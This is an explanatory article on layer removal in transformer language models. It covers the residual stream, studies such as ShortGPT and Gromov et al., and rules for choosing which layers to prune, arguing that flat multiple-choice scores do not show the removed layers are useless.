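# Misreading layer-removal robustness as evidence that transformer layers do nothing

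## Layer removal and the claims drawn from it

Layer removal, or layer pruning, is the deletion of whole layers from a trained neural network. Engineers do it to make large language models smaller and faster, since memory use and computing time fall in proportion to the number of layers deleted. Researchers who study how such models work also delete a layer and take the change in a test score as a sign of what the layer was for. Many language models keep nearly their full score on some multiple-choice benchmarks after losing a quarter or more of their layers. Some readers have concluded that the missing layers contributed little or nothing, which may be true of some layers but cannot be established from a benchmark score alone.

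A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), converts each token into a vector called an embedding, and sends these vectors through a stack of repeating units called layers. "Layer" here means one full transformer block, with an attention part that moves information between token positions and a feed-forward part (MLP) that works on each position separately. Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2-70B has 80.

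### The residual stream and what deletion changes

A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Write x(l) for the vector that enters layer l, and f for the computation that layer l performs with its own weights. Then

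x(l+1) = x(l) + f(x(l))

Substituting this rule into itself, from layer 0 up to layer L−1, gives the final vector as a sum with one term per layer:

x(L) = x(0) + f(x(0)) + f(x(1)) + … + f(x(L−1))

Deleting a layer takes one term out of the sum. It also changes the terms that come after, because every later layer computes its update from the stream as it stands at that point, and the next layer now receives the deleted layer's input. Three layers are enough to show both effects. Call their computations f0, f1 and f2, and delete the middle one:

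- Intact: x(3) = x(0) + f0(x(0)) + f1(x(1)) + f2(x(2))
- Without f1: x′(3) = x(0) + f0(x(0)) + f2(x(1))
- Difference: x(3) − x′(3) = f1(x(1)) + [f2(x(2)) − f2(x(1))]

The term f1(x(1)) is the deleted layer's own contribution. The bracketed term is the change in the output of f2, whose input now lacks that contribution. This change can point in the same direction as f1(x(1)) and add to the damage, or in the opposite direction and cancel part of it. In an 80-layer model, every layer after the deleted one adds a similar term, so the change in the final vector can be larger or smaller than the deleted layer's own contribution.

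The additive structure also helps explain why a transformer can still function after layers are removed. Elhage and colleagues point out that information persists in the stream unless a later layer actively deletes it, so removing layers from the middle of the stack leaves the contributions of earlier layers in place. Even a transformer with no layers would produce crude predictions. The embedding would go straight to the output stage, and the model would predict each token from the one just before it, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

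### Logits, loss and two ways of scoring

The output stage multiplies the final vector by a matrix, the unembedding, to produce logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The next-token loss at a position is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and lower is better for both. An average loss of 2 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4, comparable to an even choice among seven or eight tokens. A model that gave equal probability to all 32,000 tokens in the Llama-2 vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.4 and a perplexity of 32,000.

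Likelihood scoring is the usual method for multiple-choice benchmarks. The evaluator supplies the question, compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options, and marks the item correct if the right option has the highest probability. The model generates no text, and blind guessing among four options scores 25 percent. In generative scoring, the model produces an answer token by token, with each token conditioned on the previous ones. The evaluator grades that text, often with a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with the key. Blind guessing on an open question scores close to zero.

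### From image networks to ShortGPT

The experiment is older than large language models. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) ran it on image classifiers whose modules add to a running signal, as transformer layers do. They trained a residual network with 54 modules on CIFAR-10, a set of small labeled images, then deleted one module at a time without retraining. Most deletions had no noticeable effect, and deleting the modules that reduce the image's resolution had only a modest one. In VGG, a conventional network in which each layer's output replaces its input, removing any single layer reduced accuracy to chance.

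Veit and colleagues explain the result by counting paths. A signal can pass through each of n modules or skip it, so a residual network contains 2ⁿ paths from input to output, and deleting one module leaves half of them. VGG has a single path, which any deletion breaks. When they deleted more modules from the residual network at random, the error rose smoothly. They call the drop in performance slight up to 10 deletions and severe at 20. "Slight" is generous, since the error was around 20 percent with 10 modules deleted, and the paper elsewhere reports 6.10 percent for a full network of that size.

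In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied layer removal to language models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. They ranked the layers by Block Influence, which measures how much a layer changes the direction of the residual stream, and deleted those with the lowest values. Removing nine of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers this way lowered its accuracy on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding, a four-option exam covering many academic and professional subjects) from 45.39 to 43.96 percent. They concluded that certain layers "contribute minimally to overall network functionality".

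The word "overall" doesn't fit well with the rest of the results. On XSum, which asks for a short summary of a news article, the same cut lowered Llama-2-7B's score from 19.40 to 0.67. In a compressed copy of the model, with weights stored at lower precision, removing nine layers raised perplexity from 8.03 to 40.78 but barely changed MMLU accuracy (43.17 before, 43.35 after). The larger Llama-2-13B lost much less when ten of its 40 layers were removed. Its XSum score fell from 23.45 to 17.59, and its MMLU score fell from 55.00 to 54.69 according to the results table, though the paper's introduction gives the score after removal as 52.2. Men and colleagues report the damage to generated text as a limitation. They suspect that errors accumulate as the model writes, but they don't explain the damage further.

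Their summary figure, that pruned models keep about 90 percent of their performance, also needs care. It is a ratio of averages over thirteen benchmarks, and if the intact model is already guessing on a benchmark, its score there cannot fall much. Mamba-2.8B, a language model with a different design that they pruned for comparison, scored 26.29 percent on MMLU before pruning, barely above chance. It scored 24.32 percent after losing a quarter of its layers, which counts as high retention even though it had hardly any ability to lose.

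### Removing half of Llama-2-70B

*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2024) is the most useful case to examine in detail because it contains both a flat accuracy curve, which can suggest that the removed layers do nothing, and several results that contradict that interpretation.

The researchers start from the residual sum above. Losing one term would hardly matter if the terms were numerous and independent, but they are dependent because each layer's output feeds the next. The mismatch created by deleting layers should therefore generally be very damaging. It should do little harm only where the stream changes slowly from layer to layer, so that the vector entering a block of layers is close to the vector leaving it. The researchers also expected deep layers to be safer to remove than shallow ones, because a deletion near the input disturbs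 everything that follows.

This reasoning gives the selection rule. To remove n layers, they compare the vector entering layer l with the vector entering layer l+n, for every possible starting point l, by angular distance:

d(x(l), x(l+n)) = (1/π) · arccos( x(l)·x(l+n) / (‖x(l)‖ ‖x(l+n)‖) )

The distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 0.5 for vectors at right angles and 1 for opposite ones. The researchers measured it at the last token of a passage, the only position whose vector depends on the whole passage, and averaged it over 10,000 passages from C4, a large collection of web text. They then removed the block of layers with the smallest distance and fed the stream that had entered it into the first layer after it. In most models, the smallest distances were among the deeper layers. Blocks that included the final layer had the largest or nearly the largest distances, so the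 researchers concluded that the final layer should never be dropped.

They then optionally train the model briefly to repair the mismatch at the cut, a step they call healing. They used QLoRA, which stores the existing weights at 4-bit precision and trains only small added matrices, for 5,000 steps on 164 or 328 million tokens of C4. Llama-2 was originally trained on more than 2 trillion tokens, according to Men and colleagues, so even the larger healing run adds less than 0.02 percent.

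Gromov and colleagues applied the procedure to seven models from four families: Llama-2, Mistral-7B, Phi-2, and Qwen. In each model, MMLU accuracy stayed roughly flat as they removed more layers, then fell abruptly to 25 percent, the level of random guessing. The table gives the fraction of layers removed when accuracy fell for each model, and the number of layers calculated from that fraction.

| Model | Layers when intact | Fraction removed where accuracy collapses | Approximate number of layers |
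|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 45–55% | 14–18 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 45–55% | 18–22 |
| Llama-2-70B | 80 | 45–55% | 36–44 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 35% | 11 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 25% | 8 |
| Qwen-7B | 32 | 20% | 6 |
| Qwen-14B | 40 | 20% | 8 |

Healing improved MMLU accuracy only modestly and moved the collapse to slightly larger fractions of layers removed. Accuracy on BoolQ, a benchmark of yes/no questions about a given passage, also stayed flat and then fell suddenly, but healing mattered more there. The main text describes MMLU prompts with five worked examples, while the appendix describes prompts with none. The number of examples made little difference on Llama-2-13B, the model on which it was varied.

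The fraction of layers that can be removed varies widely across model families. A claim such as "half the layers of a language model are unnecessary for MMLU" fits Llama-2, but Qwen's MMLU performance breaks down with less than a quarter of its layers removed. The paper's proposed explanations are speculative: smaller models may have had more training relative to their size, which would leave less redundancy, and deeper models can spare more layers in absolute terms. It reports no experiment that decides between them.

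In 2024 Gromov and colleagues concluded that either current training methods do not properly use the parameters in the deeper layers, or the shallow layers play a critical role in storing knowledge. They also wrote, more loosely, that if one can remove large blocks with minimal effect on performance, those blocks are "likely not very important".

### The results that point the other way

Without healing, next-token loss on held-out C4 text jumped toward the level of random guessing at about the same fraction of layers removed at which MMLU accuracy collapsed. With healing, the jump disappeared, and the loss rose slowly and roughly in a straight line as more layers were removed. Even where MMLU accuracy stayed flat, each further cut made the healed model somewhat worse at predicting text. Beyond the collapse, where the healed model was guessing on MMLU, its loss remained close to that of the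 intact model. Neither measure can replace the other, partly because accuracy counts right answers while loss changes with every change in probability.

In the version published under the same title at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025) consider whether the deeper layers are "entirely useless" and add three tests on Llama-2-70B. Their first hypothesis was that these layers serve complicated computations such as reasoning. Their second was that a model needs them when it has to write many tokens before it answers, because small errors could then build up.

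GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, requires both reasoning and writing. The model gets a single attempt at each problem and writes out its working (a "chain of thought"), and a program checks the final number. HellaSwag requires commonsense inference but no writing, since the model only picks the right continuation from four. The last test was MMLU with a chain of thought before each answer, which still tests knowledge but adds a long stretch of writing.

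Scores on GSM8K and HellaSwag fell as soon as any layers were removed. Scores on chain-of-thought MMLU stayed flat over a range of removals, much as they did on ordinary MMLU. Gromov and colleagues take this as initial evidence for the reasoning hypothesis and against the long-output hypothesis. In their revised account, shallow layers likely play a critical role in storing and retrieving knowledge, while deeper layers matter for higher-level computations such as mathematical reasoning.

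The falls on GSM8K and HellaSwag are enough to rule out "entirely useless". The explanation based on reasoning is less secure, because it rests on one model and three benchmarks that differ in several ways. GSM8K requires an exact number, while both forms of MMLU require only the right choice out of four. The intact model also scored only about 43 percent on MMLU with chain of thought, compared with about 69 percent without it. Those scores are 18 and 44 points above guessing, so the chain-of-thought score had less room to fall, and its staying flat is weaker evidence that writing many tokens does no harm. ShortGPT's near-total loss on XSum, a writing task with little mathematics in it, is evidence that it does, although that result comes from a much smaller model without healing.

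Gromov and colleagues could not explain why healing removes the sudden transition in the loss but not in the accuracy. They also raised three open questions: whether knowledge is stored in the shallow layers, in the middle layers, or across many layers; whether accuracy on different tasks drops at different depths; and whether a pruning method could preserve reasoning.

### Five claims that one curve can seem to support

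People cite results of this kind for at least five different claims about a removed layer, or a removed block of layers:

1. It is dispensable for this task.
2. It is dispensable for all tasks.
3. It has no effect in the intact model.
4. It stores no knowledge.
5. The compute spent on training it was wasted.

"Dispensable" means that removal does not lower a stated score by more than a stated tolerance. The MMLU curve is direct evidence that a block is dispensable on MMLU, provided the claim names the model, the block, the tolerance and whether healing followed. For example, Llama-2-70B keeps about its usual MMLU accuracy after a block of 30 of its 80 layers, chosen by angular distance, is removed and the model is healed. This result applies to that block as a whole, not to any 30 layers. On Llama-2-7B, Gromov and colleagues found that removing random or shallow layers did clearly worse than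 removing the block their rule selected.

No number of flat benchmark curves can prove that layers are dispensable for all tasks, but a drop on a single task disproves it. Llama-2-70B's scores drop on GSM8K and HellaSwag when layers are removed, so the claim is false for that model. Writers usually make this claim implicitly, using a phrase like "overall functionality" to treat a handful of benchmarks as if they covered everything a model can do.

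A removal test compares final scores after all later layers have processed the altered input, so it doesn't directly measure what the layer does in the intact model. Likelihood scoring then reduces each answer to right or wrong. Suppose the correct option has a logit of 5.0 and its strongest rival 3.0, and removing the layer changes these to 4.0 and 3.5. The margin shrinks from 2.0 to 0.5, but the item counts as correct both times. Removal can also break some answers and fix others, leaving the average unchanged. An MMLU curve can therefore stay flat even if the layer alters every prediction the model makes.

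In the same paper, Gromov and colleagues measured angular distances on intact models, and these do provide evidence that many deep layers change the residual stream only a little. But even a small turn of the final vector could matter a great deal if the logits depend strongly on the direction of that change.

The MMLU curve gives limited evidence about where a model stores knowledge. The 2025 version carefully states that if removing a layer leaves the score unchanged, the weights in that layer are not necessary for storing the knowledge that the MMLU questions need. The layer may still hold that knowledge, since a network can store the same fact in more than one place. The exam also samples only a small part of what a model has learned, and the model only has to recognize the right option. Gromov and colleagues cite earlier studies that located factual associations in the middle layers,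 others that located them in the final layers, and work on editing facts that suggests storage is spread across many layers. Their experiment does not settle which is correct.

Testing the claim of wasted compute would require training a shallower model from scratch, with the same data and budget, and checking whether it performs as well as the deep one. The MMLU curve does not include this comparison. Being able to remove a layer after training does not show that training would have reached the same result without it.

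Veit and colleagues retrained their 54-module image network with only 23 randomly chosen modules active in each batch. It reached an error of 5.96 percent, against 6.10 percent for normal training, a difference that was not statistically significant. This shows that training can do without the longest paths, but not that 31 modules were superfluous, since all 54 were used over the course of training and all were available at test time. Veit and colleagues also acknowledged that their account is in tension with the fact that residual networks keep improving as they gain layers. Gromov and colleagues proposed repeating the pruning at successive checkpoints of a model's original training, to find out when the abrupt collapse in accuracy first appears and whether longer training leads a model to make better use of the layers that pruning now removes.

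## Choosing which layers to remove and how

Anyone running a layer-removal experiment has to choose which layers to delete and what, if anything, to put in their place. Either choice can greatly change the result. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) deleted eight of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and bridged the gaps with a fitted linear map, a method explained below. The intact model scores 68.4 percent on MMLU. Accuracy fell to 27.0 percent, close to guessing, when they deleted the layers that mattered least for predicting Wikipedia text, but only to 67.6 percent when they deleted the layers that mattered least for answering MMLU practice questions.

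### Selection rules

There are about 10.5 million ways to remove eight layers from a 32-layer model, so researchers rank the layers by some score instead of testing every set.

The scores that take the least compute measure how much a layer changes the direction of the residual stream. Block Influence is one minus the average cosine similarity between a layer's input and output, taken over every token when the intact model runs on a sample of text (the calibration set). The angular distance that Gromov and colleagues use applies the same idea to a whole block of consecutive layers, so it always selects adjacent layers. Both scores rest on the assumption that a layer barely affects the output if it barely changes the stream's direction. They also ignore length. *FinerCut* (2024) points out that two vectors with the same direction but different lengths have an angular distance of zero.

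Some evidence supports the assumption. Men and colleagues found that removing layers with higher Block Influence tended to raise perplexity more. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) compares Block Influence with a ranking based on the paper's own depth measure and finds that Block Influence better predicts which layers a model can skip.

A more direct rule uses the change in perplexity. The experimenter deletes one layer, measures perplexity on the calibration set, restores the layer, and repeats this for every other layer. The experimenter then permanently removes the layer whose absence raised perplexity least, and repeats the search on the shortened model. Unlike cosine scores, the change in perplexity reflects how all the later layers respond to the deletion. However, the rule assumes that predicting the calibration text depends on the same layers as the task of interest. Su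 and colleagues found that this assumption fails for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, where MMLU depends on middle layers that have very little effect on perplexity.

Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, propose ranking layers by the measured drop in accuracy on the task itself. If a is the accuracy of the intact model, a′ the accuracy without the layer, and r the score expected from guessing, the layer's relevance is

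1 − max(a′ − r, 0) / max(a − r, 0)

On a four-option test, a fall from 65 to 55 percent gives 1 − 30/40 = 0.25, so the model has lost a quarter of its accuracy above chance. A value of 1 means the model has fallen to chance or below, and a negative value means removal improved accuracy. The score is undefined for a model that was already at chance before removal. The rule requires a task that covers the abilities of interest and has enough items to separate a small drop from noise. On Llama-3-8B, the rankings began to settle at around 500 examples.

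Removing a quarter of Llama-3-8B's layers took an average of 4.6 hours with the accuracy rule and less than nine minutes with cosine similarity, but the accuracy rule produced models that scored higher. When Hinostroza and colleagues pruned separately for each of eight benchmarks, using that benchmark's training set, the average score was 67.49 with the accuracy rule, 59.54 with cosine similarity and 54.88 with perplexity. The intact model averaged 69.99.

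Deepest-first removal requires no measurement. The experimenter keeps the final layer and removes layers backward from the penultimate one, on the assumption that deeper layers are always safer to delete. Gromov and colleagues found that this nearly matched their angular-distance rule, but only after healing, which they treat as necessary here. In *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) removed the final layers and then fine-tuned the output stage and the last three remaining layers. They report gains of 5.62 to 17.27 percent over existing pruning methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

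It is hard to tell how much the choice of layers contributes to such a result. Hinostroza and colleagues found that a Llama-3-8B with a random quarter of its layers removed did about as well after healing as one pruned by a careful rule.

Whichever of these scores the experimenter uses, the result also depends on whether they recompute it after each removal. Hinostroza and colleagues ranked the layers of Mistral-7B on MathInstruct, a collection of math problems with solutions. Removing the eight lowest-ranked layers together would have left an accuracy of 0.22. Removing eight layers one at a time, and re-ranking the rest each time, left an accuracy of 0.44, because every removal changed how much the remaining layers mattered.

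### How a small update can decide the answer

If a layer barely changes the residual stream, deleting it barely changes the input to the next layer. The final output may still change a great deal, because later layers can respond strongly to a small difference.

Hinostroza and colleagues prove that the layer with the lowest cosine score can be essential. For any set of distinct labeled examples and any small positive number ε, they construct a transformer that classifies every example correctly and whose lowest-scoring layer, a middle layer, has a cosine score of ε. Deleting that layer makes every answer wrong.

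In this construction, the layer writes a faint signal that a later layer multiplies. The vector also has dimensions that never affect the output. Large values in those dimensions account for most of the vector's length, so the faint signal barely changes the vector's direction, while other layers get high cosine scores by changing those large values.

A simplified version needs only two numbers per vector. Let the logit of answer A be the first number, and let the logit of answer B be the same number with its sign reversed. The second number has no effect on either logit. The correct answer is A, so the first number has to end up positive. The model has three layers:

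- Layer 0 adds 100 to the second number.
- Layer 1 adds 2 to the first number.
- Layer 2 multiplies the first number by 100 and subtracts 100 from the second.

| Point in the model | Intact | Layer 1 skipped | Cosine score of the layer just applied (intact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | – |
| After layer 0 | (−1, 100) | (−1, 100) | 0.99 |
| After layer 1 | (1, 100) | (−1, 100) | 0.0002 |
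| After layer 2 | (100, 0) | (−100, 0) | 0.99 |

Layer 1 turns the vector by about one degree, so a rule based on cosine similarity would remove it first. Removing it changes the correct answer's margin from +200 to −200. Replacing 100 with 1,000 in layers 0 and 2 would make layer 1's score a hundred times smaller, but removing the layer would still flip the answer.

The theorem shows that such a network can exist, but not that training produces one. In the general proof, each example has its own token, and the network stores the labels. Su and colleagues offer evidence from trained models that sensitivity matters. They replaced blocks of layers with a linear map and compared two ways of predicting which block could be replaced with the least harm. The first used the cosine distance across the block. The second multiplied the map's error at each token by the gradient of the loss, which measures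 how strongly the loss responds to a change in each direction of the residual stream. Choosing by the gradient-weighted score gave a block within 5 percent of the best one at 19 of 22 block lengths, compared with two of 22 for cosine distance.

### Layer rankings in trained models

Hinostroza and colleagues looked for the same mismatch in three open language models, OLMo, Mistral and Pythia. Layer 16 of OLMo is the clearest case. Its cosine score is very low, but removing it lowered accuracy by an average of 66 percent across ten datasets, and to chance level on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

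They then correlated cosine scores with the change in accuracy after removal, over 28 middle layers of each model and all ten datasets. A reliable score would give a correlation near −1, since removing a layer with a higher score should reduce accuracy more. The correlations were −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. Squaring them shows that a linear relation with the cosine score accounts for about 21, 5 and 2 percent of the variation in accuracy change.

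These figures leave out the first two and last two layers, which Hinostroza and colleagues say are trivial to identify as relevant. Cosine similarity is therefore better at recognizing the most important layers than the correlations suggest. It is much less useful for choosing among the middle layers, where most pruning happens.

In a direct comparison of the rankings, the cosine score gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8 percent of cases and a substantially wrong rank in 53.6 percent. A random ranking of 28 layers would miss the exact rank about 96 percent of the time, but even a good ranking would often miss it, since noise can swap layers that have nearly equal effects. The 53.6 percent figure is therefore more informative, although it depends on how a substantial error is defined.

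The measured changes in accuracy also varied much more between tasks than the cosine scores did, so a single ranking of blocks cannot describe both MathInstruct and CodeAlpaca, a set of programming instructions. Removing block 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41 percent on MathInstruct and about 1 percent on CodeAlpaca. Removing block 23 of Mistral raised accuracy by about 25 percent on MathInstruct and lowered it by about 6 percent on CodeAlpaca.

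The researchers measured accuracy on these two datasets by scoring only the last token of each example, so a 41 percent drop on MathInstruct does not mean a 41 percent drop in solved problems. They also computed the cosine scores on long sequences made by joining many examples but measured accuracy on single examples, which may explain some of the disagreement between the two scores.

### The HellaSwag test with a different rule

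The selection rule matters especially for claims that a task needs every layer. For example, Llama-2-70B's HellaSwag score dropped immediately when Gromov and colleagues removed layers. They selected those layers without reference to HellaSwag, so removing different ones might not have caused the immediate drop.

Hinostroza and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama-3-8B. Removing layers by the cosine-based rule again caused early drops in accuracy on HellaSwag and GSM8K. When they instead removed layers one at a time by measured accuracy drop, the model kept over 75 percent accuracy on HellaSwag with about seven of its 32 layers (22 percent) gone, compared with 78.94 percent for the intact model. At least in this model, a commonsense reasoning test does not require every layer. The result was weaker on GSM8K, where removing two blocks caused minimal loss. These findings therefore count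 more against the claim that reasoning in general uses most of the network than against the same claim about mathematical reasoning.

Part of the improvement on HellaSwag comes from removing layers one at a time. When the researchers applied the cosine rule this way, accuracy fell less abruptly, though the accuracy rule still did better. They had also ranked the layers on HellaSwag's own training set. The experiment therefore shows only that some set of about seven layers is dispensable for HellaSwag, not that those layers play no part in commonsense reasoning.

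How well accuracy drops identify removable layers depends on the task used to measure them. Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama-3-8B's layers and tested the same pruned model on all eight benchmarks. The average score was 65.04 when they ranked the layers on a mixture of training data from the eight benchmarks, but only 50.23 when they used C4 web text, well below the 60.1 achieved by ranking with cosine similarity. Performance on MMLU and BoolQ held up only when the mixture included some training data from those benchmarks.

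A rise in accuracy after pruning also needs careful interpretation. A model pruned specifically for BoolQ scored 84.04 percent on it, compared with 82.02 percent for the intact model. But Su and colleagues warn that pruning shifts a model's general preference for "yes" or "no", which can move the BoolQ score by 20 points or more. On other benchmarks, scores barely change even when pruning damages the model.

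### Skipping, averaging and fitting a map

So far, "removing" a layer has mostly meant skipping it, which sets its update to zero. Zero is not a neutral value if the layer normally adds something similar at every token, because the later layers were trained with that addition present.

One alternative is mean ablation, which replaces the layer's update with its average over many inputs. The average contains no information about the current input, but it keeps the residual stream closer to its usual position.

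Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *ReplaceMe*, go further and fit a linear map to stand in for a whole block of layers. Let m be the output of the MLP just before the block, y the rest of the stream at that point, and z the stream that normally leaves the block. They choose a matrix T so that, on calibration text,

y + mT ≈ z

The least-squares version has an exact formula for T. Since T directly follows the last weight matrix of that MLP, one can replace that matrix with the product of the two, which is the same size. The shortened model gains no parameters and needs no further training.

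Shopkhoev and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama-2-7B in this way and report that the model kept 92.5 percent of its original average score over ten benchmarks. The drop varied widely between benchmarks. MMLU accuracy fell from 46.8 to 46.4 percent, while the score on CHID, a test of Chinese idioms, fell from 41.6 to 25.2.

A surviving score has a different meaning under each method:

| Method | What the next layer receives | What a surviving score suggests |
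|---|---|---|
| Skipping | The deleted layer's input | The layer is dispensable on this test |
| Average output | That input plus the layer's average update | At most the average update matters on this test |
| Fitted linear map | The earlier stream, with the last MLP output transformed | A linear function can do the layer's work on this test |

Successfully replacing a block with a linear map is weak evidence that the block did nothing, because the map's output varies with the input and may reproduce much of what the block computed. It is better evidence that the block's computation was simple.

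### Damage from unfamiliar input

A layer with a low cosine score can still be important. Conversely, performance may drop sharply after a layer is skipped because the next layer receives an input unlike any it received in training, so a large drop doesn't by itself show that the skipped layer performed a specific function for the task.

In the two-number example, suppose layer 1 adds 2 to the first number for every input. Skipping the layer flips the answer, so it looks essential. But substituting its average update, which is also 2, restores the answer, because the later layer depends on the offset and layer 1 contributes no information about the question. Now suppose layer 1 adds 2 when the right answer is A and nothing when it is B. If the two cases are equally common, the average update is 1. Substituting it makes the first number 0 every time, so the model can no longer tell A from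 B, because the average removes the information layer 1 carried about the question.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) divides the damage from ablating a component into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information that the component supplied about the current input. Spoofing occurs when the replacement value gives later components misleading information, either by making one input resemble another or by producing a combination of activations that never occurred in training. Skipping a layer can cause both.

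To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the best constant to replace a component's output. They start from the component's average output and adjust it by gradient descent to bring the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the intact model's. No replacement that ignores the input can do better on average than the best constant. Even a random replacement can't, because its expected loss is an average of the losses from different constants, which cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Any extra damage from using zero, average or randomly drawn values must therefore come from spoofing.

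They tested this on GPT-2 small, using sentences in which the model has to name the person who receives an object. For the median component, replacing the output with the best constant caused 11.1 percent as much damage as replacing it with zero, and 33.0 percent as much as replacing it with its average. By this measure, nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component was spoofing. The components were individual attention heads and MLPs in a small model, so the proportions may differ for whole layers of a large one. The method also does not count a component's constant contribution. Layer 1 in the first version of the example would score zero, even though the otherwise intact model fails without it.

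Su and colleagues provide more recent evidence for whole layers. They evaluated about 53,000 pruned versions of four models, testing each version both with the removed layers skipped and with the linear map of Shopkhoev and colleagues in their place. In Llama-3.1-8B, skipping the best set of 12 layers raised perplexity from 13.7 to 84.2. Adding linear maps to the same shortened model lowered it to 44.1, which repaired a substantial part of the damage without restoring any layers. The maps didn't always help. In Qwen3-14B, with the best set of eight layers to skip removed from its 40, adding maps raised perplexity from 23.1 to 25.6.

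Unfamiliar input is also a common explanation for why the damage from removing several layers differs from the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) attributes the difference to the altered stream that each deletion passes to later layers. Su and colleagues tested a version of this explanation after finding that, apart from a few critical groups mostly near the input, removing two nearby layer groups together usually did more damage than the sum of removing each separately. If a shift in the stream caused the extra damage, replacing each removed group with its average update should have reduced it. The extra damage remained, and they attribute it to lost computation. Their test covers only the extra damage from joint removal, so it does not rule out unfamiliar input as a cause of the damage from removing one layer. An average update also corrects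 only the typical shift, so the next layer can still receive unfamiliar input on individual examples.

The removal method changes which layers are best to remove. When Su and colleagues simply skipped four or more two-layer groups, the set with the lowest perplexity was always split into two or three separate runs of layers, and the best single block had a perplexity 18 to 588 percent higher. When they replaced the removed layers with linear maps, the best set was either one block or one block plus a second run, because a single map can absorb the combined effect of adjacent layers. With 12 layers removed from Llama-3.1-8B, the set chosen for skipping had a perplexity of 44.1 after linear maps were added, while the set chosen with the maps in place had a perplexity of 35.1.

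## Choosing test tasks that can register the damage

A model with some layers removed can score almost as well as before on a multiple-choice exam yet fail most problems in a mathematics contest. The two tasks require different abilities, but the scoring rule also matters, because under some rules a model can be considerably damaged before its score changes.

### How a right answer survives

Suppose the model assigns the logits below to the four options of a question, and removing a layer halves the correct option's logit without changing the other three.

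| Option | Logit, intact | Probability, intact | Logit, layer removed | Probability, layer removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 3.0 | 0.78 | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.12 |

The softmax divides e^3.0, about 20.1, by the sum for all four options, about 25.7, which gives the correct option a probability of 0.78. After the removal, it divides 4.5 by 10.1, which gives 0.45. The loss on the correct option more than triples, from 0.25 to 0.81, but likelihood scoring marks the answer correct both times.

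The margin has shrunk from 2.0 to 0.5, so a second removal that lowered option A's logit by slightly more than 0.5 would make the answer wrong. If many questions lose margin at a similar rate, accuracy will stay flat for a while and then fall within a few removals. This may partly explain the plateau and sudden collapse that Gromov and colleagues found on MMLU, although an accuracy curve alone can't confirm it. Sampling answers would reveal the damage earlier. A model that sampled from the probabilities in the table would be right 78 percent of the time when intact and 45 percent without the layer.

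Guessing also makes up for part of any loss. A model that knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest will score about 70. If removing layers makes it lose 20 of those answers, it guesses on 60 questions and scores about 55. It has lost a third of what it knew, but its score has fallen by only about a fifth. The relevance score of Hinostroza and colleagues corrects for this by counting only points above chance, which here fall by a third, from 45 to 30.

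Once a model's accuracy falls to 25 percent, the chance level on a four-option multiple-choice test, further damage does not lower the score. A model that can no longer write a sentence scores about the same as one that understands the question but cannot tell which option is correct.

### Answers that change in both directions

Accuracy can stay level while many individual answers change. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) calls an answer a "flip" if compressing the model changes it from correct to incorrect or the reverse. The paper mainly studies quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision. Across six quantization schemes and seven benchmarks, accuracy changed by no more than 2 percent, but as many as 13.6 percent of the answers flipped.

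Dutta and colleagues explain the near balance between losses and gains by the top margin, the gap in probability between a model's two most probable options. On MMLU, the top margin of Llama-2-70B's chat version averaged 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong, so its incorrect answers change more easily. After quantization to 4 bits, 13.2 percent of its incorrect answers changed, compared with 5.0 percent of its correct ones. Without this difference, we would expect losses to outnumber gains, because a correct answer becomes incorrect if it moves to any of three other options, while an incorrect answer has to move to the single right one.

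Applying those rates to a model with 600 right answers out of 1,000 shows how the changes cancel. About 30 right answers become wrong, and about 53 wrong answers change. If the wrong answers moved to the other options at random, 18 would become right and the score would fall by 1.2 points. Dutta and colleagues note that the share that becomes right is usually above one third, because the remaining options are not equally likely. If half of the 53 became right, the score would fall by only 0.4 points, even though 56 questions had changed between right and wrong. Also counting changes from one wrong option to another would raise the MMLU flip figures by 43 percent.

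The same thing happens under layer removal. Dutta and colleagues dropped deeper layers from Llama-2-13B, following Gromov and colleagues, and counted flips on MMLU. Flips rose almost linearly with the number of layers dropped, including at the early stages, where accuracy did not change.

This is good evidence against the claim that removing the layers leaves the model's behavior unchanged. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the layers are dispensable for MMLU, since a model that gets 28 questions newly wrong and 28 newly right keeps the same score. Many flips also occur on questions where the model was already close to guessing. Dutta and colleagues call flips a warning that behavior has changed, which may or may not lead to visible damage in use.

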